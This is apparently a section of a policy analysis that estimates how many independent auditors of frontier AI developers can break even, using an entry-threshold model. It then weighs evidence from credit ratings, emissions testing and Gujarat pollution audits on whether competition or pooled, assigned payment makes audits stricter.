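The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is a rough check on the high estimate. The institute's £66 million a year comes to at most £660,000 for each of its technical staff, though some of that money pays for other employees and research. The high estimate of $750,000 per person is somewhat less than that in pounds.

A firm could still choose to spend far more than $30 million. Accenture plans to invest $200 million a year in its work with Anthropic. If developers came to expect that much capacity from an auditor, smaller firms would have to spend more or settle for the simpler audits.

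## An estimate for frontier AI audits

Six clients can support two auditors of frontier AI, on plausible assumptions. The estimate uses Bresnahan and Reiss's break-even formula, but counts AI developers instead of townspeople. Fairly small changes in fees or costs would lower the estimate to one auditor.

### Two firms for six clients

Suppose that every client buys one audit a year and that the firms share the clients equally. N firms then break even when the number of clients is at least:

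N × F / (margin per audit with N firms)

The middle estimate for 2028 is six clients. In the base case, the fixed cost, F, is $12 million a year, an illustrative figure for a firm of 25 people. It adds $4 million for ten specialists at $400,000 each to the $8 million estimated for a new firm with 15 staff.

The margins are pure assumptions because there are no published fees for frontier audits to base them on. Developers and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders rarely see the terms. The base case assumes a margin per audit of $6 million with one firm in the market, $4 million with two, $3 million with three and $2.7 million with four. If each audit costs the firm $1 million in computing, travel and outside experts, the corresponding fees are $7 million, $5 million, $4 million and $3.7 million.

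Fees in older markets suggest that these amounts are possible but high. The Big Four earn about £4.4 million for auditing an average FTSE 350 client, and a laboratory earns about $1 million for testing a new voting system.

The table shows how many clients the market needs in total, rounded up, for three levels of fixed cost.

| Firms | Margin per audit, $ million | Clients needed if F is $12 million | Clients needed if F is $6 million | Clients needed if F is $4 million |
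|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 18 | 9 | 6 |

In the base case, six clients are just enough to support two firms, and supporting a third would take twice as many clients. Halving the fixed cost adds only one firm, because the third firm also lowers the fee. The $4 million column represents firms with other business, such as accounting networks, that need frontier audits to pay for only part of their AI team, and the formula gives four of these firms.

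### What if auditors compete like doctors or plumbers?

Under the assumed margins, each firm needs two clients when it is alone, three when it has one rival and four when it has two. The entry threshold ratio is therefore 1.5 for the second firm and 1.33 for the third. Other patterns of competition give different results, even with the same $12 million fixed cost and $6 million margin for a single firm.

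| How competition changes as firms enter | Clients needed for two firms | Clients needed for three firms | Firms that six clients support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees stay the same | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| As among plumbers | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Cournot competition | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Base case | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| As among tire dealers | 8 | About 14 | 1 |
| As among doctors | 8 | 14 | 1 |

The rows for doctors and tire dealers may be too pessimistic. Assuming equal fixed costs, as the base case does, Bresnahan and Reiss estimated second-firm ratios of 1.56 for doctors and 1.32 for tire dealers, compared with 1.5 in the base case. But at the doctors' ratio, two auditors would need slightly more than six clients, so the market would have room for only one.

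### Clients come one at a time

The formula allows firms to have fractions of a client. With a fixed cost of $4 million, it allows four firms with one and a half clients each. In reality, two firms would have two clients and two would have one. A firm with one client would earn $2.7 million, which wouldn't cover its fixed cost, so it would close. With three firms, each would have two clients, earn $6 million, and survive.

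A better rule is to round the number of clients each firm needs up to a whole number before multiplying by the number of firms. With a fixed cost of $6 million, two firms then need four clients instead of three, and four firms need 12 instead of nine. The base case still gives two firms, because each needs exactly three clients.

Both firms only break even, though, each earning $12 million from its three clients and spending $12 million. If one of the six developers merges with another or abandons frontier models, one auditor has two clients left and earns $8 million, a loss of $4 million a year. If that auditor closes, the survivor can raise its margin to $6 million per client and earn $30 million from five clients. A newcomer that understood the market would stay away despite those earnings, because five clients are too few to support two firms.

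An extra fixed cost has a similar effect. METR (2026) increased its spending on security after two incidents that year. In March attackers stole an access key and used a large amount of METR's computing credits, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information. If events like these added $1 million a year to each auditor's costs, two firms would need seven clients. They would also need seven if each had to recover $5 million of start-up spending over five years, which the base case leaves out.

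A firm can survive some bad years if it has patient investors, donors or a parent company. The estimate of two covers only firms that can sustain themselves on fees, so the number operating in any one year could be higher.

### Tenders

Developers might choose auditors by asking for bids. Each auditor would already have hired staff it must pay whether it wins or loses, so any fee above the $1 million avoidable cost would be better than losing the client. Identical firms would undercut each other until the fee was close to $1 million, which would leave little to cover staff pay. A second firm that foresaw this would not enter.

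With only one auditor, a tender would no longer save the developers money, because no other firm could bid. The six developers would then each pay $7 million a year, or $42 million in total, compared with $30 million if two firms had shared the market at $5 million per developer.

Actual tenders should be less extreme. A firm with 25 staff may be unable to audit all six developers, especially given the shortage of specialists that Irwin describes, and it has no reason to cut its fee to win work it can't do. Auditors also differ, and a developer worried about biological weapons might pay more for the firm with better biologists. But in the base case, even a small fall in fees would cause losses. If tenders reduced the two-firm margin by a tenth, to $3.6 million, each firm would earn $10.8 million and lose $1.2 million a year.

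### Bargaining with six large companies

Even without a tender, a developer that supplies a third of an auditor's income can demand a lower fee. If that bargaining halves every margin in the base case, one firm needs four clients and two firms need 12, so six clients support only one firm.

The small fines in Illinois could strengthen developers' bargaining position. If developers refused to pay more for an audit than the $2.6 million a year they might owe for skipping it, the margin would be $1.6 million and even a single auditor would need eight clients. Few developers are likely to insist on that limit, but the base case depends heavily on their willingness to pay several million dollars for an audit.

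Developers also have a reason to pay more than they must. A second auditor reduces the margin from $6 million to $4 million, which saves six developers a total of $12 million a year, the same as the second auditor's fixed cost.

With five developers, the auditor that has two clients is $4 million short. If those two clients cover the gap, each pays a margin of $6 million, as much as a monopolist would charge, so they gain nothing from keeping the auditor open. If all five developers split the $4 million, each pays only $800,000 extra. But three would be paying a firm that does not audit them, and each would prefer the others to pay. The payments could also count as a financial interest if that firm later wanted to audit one of the three.

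### When conflicts rule out an auditor

The Illinois bill bans financial ties between an auditor and the developer it audits, except payment for the audit, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. This can leave a developer with fewer eligible auditors than there are auditing firms.

In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), two founders of an AI assurance company argue that the ban is a problem for specialised evaluators, because many of them have research relationships with developers. They go too far in treating research ties as forbidden, since the law is about financial interests, though a research contract that pays the evaluator could well be disqualifying. Their company would also benefit if developers avoided those evaluators.

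Some evaluators also sell products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says Apollo has taken steps towards working inside developers, and Apollo's website promotes a monitoring product called Watcher. A developer that bought a large Watcher subscription might have to find another auditor.

Suppose conflicts prevent auditor A from working for one developer and auditor B from working for another. Each of these two developers has only one eligible auditor, which can charge the monopoly margin of $6 million. The other four can still choose, and each pays a margin of $4 million. If the auditors split those four evenly, each earns $14 million, $2 million more than it needs. Conflicts can therefore make the auditors more financially secure while leaving some developers with no choice of auditor.

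Conflicts can also force a firm to close. If auditor A has conflicts with four of the six developers, it can earn at most $8 million from the other two, which is not enough to pay its staff. If each firm had conflicts with a third of the developers, the market would need at least three firms to give every developer two eligible auditors, and three firms need 12 clients.

Politics could narrow the choice further. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. A developer that wants to please the White House might avoid hiring such a firm even if the law allows it.

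### Rotation

Illinois does not make developers change auditors, but a future law might. A new auditor has to learn how the company is organised, where it keeps its records and how its tests work. If this adds $1.5 million to the cost of the first audit and developers must change auditors every three years, rotation adds an average of $500,000 a year per client. The two-firm margin then falls to $3.5 million, and two firms would need seven clients. Rotation every ten years, the limit for online platforms in the EU, would add only $150,000 a year per client, but two firms that were just breaking even would still lose money.

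Fees could rise to compensate. In a market with two auditors, a developer that has to leave one must hire the other, which can charge more because it has no competitor for that contract. If this raised the margin from $3.5 million to $5 million, two firms would need only five clients in total by the formula, or six if each firm must have a whole number of clients. Rotation would then keep a second auditor in business at the developers' expense, but developers would need a third firm to have a real choice of auditor when they changed.

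Two auditors can exchange clients without either losing income if both clients switch at the same time. If one developer moves a year before the other, one auditor has four clients for that year and the other has two. The auditor with two loses about $4 million that year, not counting any change in fees.

### Two auditors for each developer

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each frontier developer to bring in several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks. The forum's founding members include METR and other evaluators, which would gain from this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI has already moved in this direction, signing agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies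 the internal workings of models.

The effect on the number of firms depends on how developers divide the work. If each of the six developers buys two complete audits a year from different firms, there are 12 audits to sell, enough for three firms to do four each. Each developer would pay $8 million a year, compared with $5 million for one audit in the base case.

If two general auditors instead share each audit and split the fee, the market's total revenue stays the same. Each firm still needs a full team, so the six developers still support two firms, with each firm working for all six.

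The number of firms can grow if auditors specialise. For example, one kind of firm could examine protection against theft while another tests dangerous abilities. If each firm needs half the team, with a fixed cost of $6 million, and earns half the margin, six clients can support two firms of each kind, or four in total. But a developer that wants its dangerous abilities tests done still has only two firms to choose from, so counting four auditors would exaggerate the competition.

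OpenAI's four assessors are therefore weak evidence that the market can support four auditing firms. METR takes no money from developers, and Mowshowitz notes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI still presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Developers may prefer several narrow assessments to one complete audit, and narrow assessments earn each firm less.

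### Selling to other businesses

If a firm earns $6 million a year from other customers, after the costs of serving them, frontier audits need to cover only the remaining $6 million of its $12 million fixed cost. If every firm did this, six frontier clients could support three firms.

The market for less demanding work is large. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, 84 of them specialists. The industry employed more than 12,500 people, or about 24 per firm, and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Growth forecasts differ too much to be very useful. The government expected the British market to pass £6.5 billion by 2035, while a private study projected that the world market would reach $276 billion by 2030.

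Judging by the same figures, an auditor would struggle to pay for frontier specialists from this work. The industry added about £81,000 of value per worker, which has to cover both pay and profit, while a frontier specialist costs the auditor $400,000 a year. Lower British salaries explain only part of the difference. An auditor would probably have to do the ordinary work with cheaper staff and use the profit to support its frontier team.

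The firm would also need 120 business customers to earn $6 million, if a typical one brings in $50,000 after avoidable costs. A security assessor such as Schellman may already have that many clients, but a laboratory of 25 researchers would first have to build a sales department. A small firm might earn extra money more easily from software such as Watcher, because selling one more subscription costs very little.

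### Are there enough people?

Two firms of 25 specialists need 50 people and three need 75, while METR and Apollo together employ between 36 and 70.

Placing evaluators inside developers takes even more staff. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, according to Irwin. A team of six at each of six developers would take 36 people, and two competing teams at each would take 72. At $400,000 per person, a team of six costs $2.4 million a year. The auditor's fee would have to cover this cost, though the auditor could avoid the cost if it lost the client.

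Hiring academics part-time could help. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and professors, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could use the extra income. Suppose an auditor replaces ten of its 25 permanent staff with academics paid by the job. Its fixed cost falls from $12 million to $8 million. If the academics add $500,000 to the cost of each audit, the two-firm margin falls to $3.5 million. Six clients still support only two firms, but each firm now makes a profit of $2.5 million with three clients, and if it loses one, it loses $1 million a year instead of $4 million.

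If governments require audits, Brundage and colleagues advise them to monitor whether there is enough auditing capacity, and to train people or encourage new firms if too few auditors control the market. They do not set a target for the number of auditors.

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access, and at the other, many outside auditors have more independence but less access. In the formula, the embedded evaluators would have high fixed costs and the outside auditors low ones. Governments and developers will therefore influence the number of auditors when they decide what an audit involves, even if they never set the number directly.

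### Fixed cost matters most

The next table uses the low, middle and high estimates for the number of clients (three, six and 12) and for fixed cost ($2.5 million, $8 million and $30 million), plus the base-case fixed cost of $12 million. Margins are the same as in the base case, and every firm must have a whole number of clients.

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms with 3 clients | Firms with 6 clients | Firms with 12 clients |
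|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million (low) | 3 | At least 4 | At least 4 |
| $8 million (middle) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $12 million (base case) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $30 million (high) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows "at least 4" because the assumed margins stop at four firms. If the margin stayed at $2.7 million beyond four firms, an auditor with a fixed cost of $2.5 million could cover it with one client, and six developers could each have their own auditor. That would be an odd market, because every auditor would depend on the company it audits for all its frontier income.

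The estimate depends most on fixed cost. With six clients, the market supports at least four firms at the low fixed-cost estimate but only one at the high estimate. At the middle fixed-cost estimate, three clients support one firm and 12 support four. Fixed cost has the larger effect mainly because it is more uncertain. Its high estimate is 12 times its low one, while the high number of clients is only four times the low number.

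Margins matter just as much in the formula, and the evidence for them is the weakest. With six clients and a fixed cost of $8 million, the market supports one firm if every margin is halved and three if every margin is doubled.

The bottom row probably understates how many firms the market can support, because developers should expect to pay more for a deeper audit. If a firm with a fixed cost of $30 million could earn two and a half times the base-case margins, six clients would again support two firms. Each developer would pay a margin of $10 million a year, plus the avoidable cost of the audit. That is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions, so developers are more likely to forgo a deep audit because they don't want one than because they can't afford it.

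The low fixed cost in the top row applies to established firms doing basic audits. Developers may pay less for these audits, in which case the market would support fewer firms than the table shows. For instance, if the two-firm margin were $800,000, six clients could not quite support two firms even at a fixed cost of $2.5 million.

A law can raise both margins and fixed costs. Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill that, according to Irwin, would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. If each of the three yearly evaluations added $1 million to the auditor's margin, six clients could support three firms at the base-case fixed cost of $12 million. But if every firm had to hire 20 more specialists to do the evaluations, its fixed cost would rise to $20 million and the market would again support only two firms.

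## Whether more auditors or a different payer makes audits stricter

In the base case, six developers can support two auditors, but this doesn't mean that two auditors are better than one. A firm enters a market when it expects its fees to cover its costs, regardless of how its entry affects its rivals or the quality of audits.

### When free entry brings too many firms

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, compared the number of firms that enter a market with the number that would be best for buyers and sellers together. They imagined a planner who decides how many firms may enter but cannot control the prices they charge afterwards. When one more firm enters, the combined gain of buyers and sellers changes by roughly:

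π_N + N × (P_N − c) × Δq_N

Here π_N is the newcomer's profit after paying its fixed cost, P_N − c is the margin on each unit, and Δq_N is the change in each existing firm's sales. That change is negative if the newcomer takes customers from its rivals, which Mankiw and Whinston call business stealing. Under free entry, firms keep entering until π_N is zero. This leaves only the negative term, so the last firm to enter makes buyers and sellers as a group worse off.

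Free entry can produce far more firms than the best number. Under Cournot competition, the number of firms plus one grows with the square root of the ratio of demand to fixed cost when entry is free, while the best number plus one grows only with the cube root.

| Best number of firms | Number that enter | Loss, as a share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 13 | 5.2% |
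| 8 | 26 | 3.8% |

Suppose each firm in the top row has a fixed cost of $1 million. The four unnecessary firms spend $4 million on fixed costs, but the extra sales from lower prices are worth only $1.5 million.

AI audits could be even more wasteful, because a lower fee does not lead to more audits if the law already requires each developer to buy one. In the base case, a second auditor saves the developers $12 million a year and reduces the first auditor's profit by $24 million. The $12 million difference is the second auditor's fixed cost, which pays for a team to repeat the first team's preparations.

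If newcomers offer something different, too few firms may enter instead of too many, because a newcomer's fees capture only part of what buyers gain from the wider choice. Mankiw and Whinston show that either outcome can occur, depending on the form of demand. Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero (2011) point out that the excess-entry result also assumes identical firms. A newcomer that does the same work with a much smaller team might lower total costs.

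A second AI auditor with different methods might notice a danger that the first would miss. Most of that benefit would go to the public, which does not pay the fee. A second auditor would justify its cost of $12 million a year if it reduced the yearly chance of an incident causing $1 billion in damage by 1.2 percentage points. But it could also increase that chance if competing for clients made both auditors more lenient.

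### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay, and prefer high ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded in the 1990s and 2000s. Many policymakers expected more competition to improve ratings.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found the opposite. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than 10% in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. This variation let Becker and Milbourn compare the older agencies' ratings in industries where competition from Fitch had grown by different amounts.

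As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the returns investors demanded on the bonds. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe where Fitch's share was small, and 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was large.

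Fitch might simply have grown fastest in industries that were hard to rate. Becker and Milbourn tested this by predicting defaults from companies' accounts, and the predictions were no less accurate where Fitch had a large market share.

Later research is divided. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The effect of competition seems to depend on which competitor gains share.

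One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that agencies protect their reputations to secure future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so an agency has less to lose from a misleading rating. The same could happen in AI auditing. A single auditor in the base case earns a profit of $24 million a year, which it would lose if a scandal closed it. After a second auditor enters, both only break even and have no profit to protect. But a regulator may not dare to close the only auditor, however bad its work.

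### Garages that pass more cars

Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests whether or not the cars are clean. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which suggests that leniency helps garages keep customers. Garages with many competitors may differ in other ways, such as the cars they test, so competition might not explain the whole difference in pass rates.

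*Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that competition is especially likely to corrupt firms when they cannot compete freely on price. A garage that can't lower the price of a test can still attract customers by making it easier to pass. Fixing the fee for AI audits would prevent the ruinously low bids that could put a second auditor out of business, but if developers still chose their auditor, the two firms might compete on leniency instead.

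Changing auditors takes more effort than changing garages, because a new auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. That gives an AI auditor some protection, though X still replaced its auditor after one critical report. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, by the US government agency NTIA, quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning to the agency that AI companies may be reluctant to hire auditors who do rigorous work.

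Specialisation might help make audits stricter. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by moving into niches. A developer that dislikes a biosecurity specialist's findings cannot replace that specialist with a firm that only examines protection against theft.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

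The best evidence on changing the payer comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. It certified the auditors, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and could withdraw certification for false reports.

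The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. It had four parts:

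- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- **Checks.** Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

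Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

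About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the pollution limits hardly changed.

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, pooled payment, a higher fee and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does not show that changing the payer would work by itself, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, they would look for lenient ones even if the money came from a pool. Only the bonuses have some separate evidence, because they began a year later. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard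 deviations compared with the other plants. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

An AI audit would be harder to check than a chimney reading, which a second engineer can repeat with the same equipment. Two AI auditors may reach different conclusions about a safety policy without either being wrong. Gujarat also had more auditors to assign, with 42 audit firms taking part in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI developer. They also expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, but conclude from American experience that it is not enough without regulation.

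The researchers tentatively estimate the new system's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Research funds paid for the pool, so the experiment did not test whether plants would willingly pay into one.

### Rewarding auditors when nothing goes wrong

A government that wants better AI audits could also pay auditors a bonus on top of their fees. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, studied such bonuses with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually adopt the strategies with the highest payoffs. Auditors in their model choose between high-quality work, which can reveal unsafe development, and low-quality work, which never does. High-quality work costs more than clients will pay. The government cannot tell the two apart, but AI companies can, and they choose how safely to behave after seeing their auditor's quality.

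A flat payment to every auditor doesn't make audits stricter, because bad auditors get it too. Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch looks more promising, but Bova et al. warn that these "Adversarial Incentives" can destroy the market. A company that knows its auditor is good will behave safely, so the auditor catches no one and earns no reward. Auditors then stop paying for high-quality work, and companies go back to taking risks.

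Bova et al. instead recommend "Vigilant Incentives", under which the government pays every auditor unless it finds evidence that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A good auditor can then earn money for auditing a company that behaves well. The bonuses in Gujarat had the same advantage, because auditors could earn them for accurate reports on clean plants as well as dirty ones.

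Suppose a good audit costs $2 million more than a bad one, and the reward is $5 million. A good auditor's client behaves safely, so the auditor keeps the whole reward and gains $3 million. A bad auditor's client takes risks, and the auditor keeps the reward only if the government doesn't find out. If the government discovers 30% of these failures, a bad auditor earns $3.5 million on average, more than a good one. Good work pays better only if the government discovers more than 40% of failures, which it can't do without skilled staff of its own.

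The reward increases the margin in the break-even condition. In the base case, an extra $3 million per audit would let the market support a third auditor and would cost the government $30 million a year.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Concentrating the market among about ten auditors did not change the results, but concentrating AI development among about ten companies weakened the benefits of the rewards. Frontier AI has even fewer companies. Better auditors may also slow down companies whose systems pose little risk, which Bova et al. call overregulation.

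### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the Gujarat system for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to developers.

A clearinghouse that set the fees would control the margin in the break-even condition, so competition would no longer push the margin down. But the clearinghouse would still need enough money to cover each auditor's fixed cost, F. To support three auditors instead of two, it would have to raise the margin from $4 million to $6 million, as much as a single auditor would charge in an open market. Accreditation would also increase F.

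Pooling the fees would do more to protect auditors from the loss of a client. The clearinghouse could pay each of the two auditors $12 million a year to keep a team ready, plus $1 million for each audit. If two of the six developers merged, the remaining five would each pay $5.8 million instead of $5 million, and neither auditor would have to close. An auditor that wrote a critical report would not lose income, because the developer could not move its fee to another firm.

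The plan's main weakness is that developers may choose not to join. If two of the six stayed out, the other four would each have to pay $7 million to support the same two auditors, which might persuade more of them to leave. The developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out. A compulsory levy would solve this, but Congress would have to pass it. Until then, developers might join if customers or insurers trusted an assigned auditor more than one the developer had picked.

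Political interference is another risk. The federation expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent, and wants Congress to ensure that those agencies can still supervise private auditors. But an agency under political pressure could send a hostile auditor to a developer that the government disliked. Assigning auditors by lottery would make that harder, but if there were only two auditors and one had a conflict of interest, the other would have to be assigned without a lottery.

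Independent auditors also achieve little if the law gives them little to examine. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An assigned auditor in Illinois would still check a developer against a safety framework the developer wrote.

### A public auditor beside private ones

Governments can also do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes to see when governments do this. The nine cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, electricity networks and government contractors. All are American except the one for online platforms, which is the EU's.

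They split each audit into developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors. Across the nine regimes, governments tend to do more where a few companies dominate the industry. They also do more where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive, or the companies' claims are expensive to verify.

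Frontier AI fits all these descriptions. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could examine governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access, under public supervision. They also suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and funding the system with both public money and industry fees.

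Nine cases are too few to show that concentration causes governments to take over audits, and Stein and colleagues did not measure whether public audits work better. Still, the pattern has a practical reason, since a public body can examine every company itself when an industry has only a few, but needs private help to carry out a large number of audits.

A public auditor reduces both the fixed cost and the margin of private auditors. Suppose a government institute takes over the tests for dangerous abilities. Each private auditor then needs only half its team, so F falls from $12 million to $6 million, and the margin with two firms falls from $4 million to $3 million. Six developers still support two auditors, but each auditor now earns a profit of $3 million and could lose one client and still break even. If the institute took over nearly everything, the margin might fall faster than F,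 and private auditors would leave.

Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that governments can hire enough specialists if they are willing to pay, although the usual objection is that they cannot. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of them. A public institute of that size would compete with private auditors for the same people and drive up salaries.

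The strongest reason to involve the government is that a law could give a public auditor the right to inspect AI models without the developer's permission. Even a donor-funded evaluator such as METR needs that permission. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show why such a right matters. In the model, an AI company makes its systems only as open to inspection as its customers require, because greater openness makes penalties more likely. In a worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when customers cannot easily switch suppliers and nobody has independent audit rights. Easier switching reduces it to 27%, and adding independent audits reduces it to zero. The figures are only illustrative, but the drop to zero comes from evidence that the company cannot control, which a new payer alone does not provide.

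### Supporting a second auditor

Governments or developers could also pay to keep a second firm in business. Mankiw and Whinston show that a market can end up with too few firms because firms come in whole numbers, though never more than one too few if their products are identical. In one of their examples, two firms would cut prices to cost, so only one enters, even though buyers and sellers together would be better off with two. The loss can approach a quarter of the market's potential gain.

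By itself, their example does not justify subsidizing AI audits. The gain in it comes from extra sales at lower prices, and developers would buy no more audits than the law requires. The better reason for a subsidy is that a regulator can suspend a careless auditor if another is ready to replace it, as the EAC did when it suspended one of its voting-machine laboratories.

A subsidy covers part of F. If the number of developers fell from six to five, $4 million a year would keep the second auditor in business in the base case. Supporting a third auditor would cost far more. With six developers, three auditors would have two clients each and a margin of $3 million, so each would be $6 million short, or $18 million in total. A funder with a limited budget would therefore do better to support a second auditor, and probably not a third.

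The studies of ratings and emissions tests raise the objection that a second auditor might make both firms more lenient. The subsidy could depend on the second auditor meeting a standard of accuracy, but somebody would have to check its work. A government might instead hire the second auditor to recheck the first one's audits. Two rechecks a year at a margin of $4 million each would bring in $8 million, twice what the second auditor needs to survive with only two clients.

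However, an auditor that rechecks a rival's work can win clients by finding fault with it, or the two can agree to overlook each other's mistakes. The engineering colleges in Gujarat never competed to audit the plants whose readings they repeated. A public institute could do the rechecks just as independently, but the second auditor would then need another source of subsidy.
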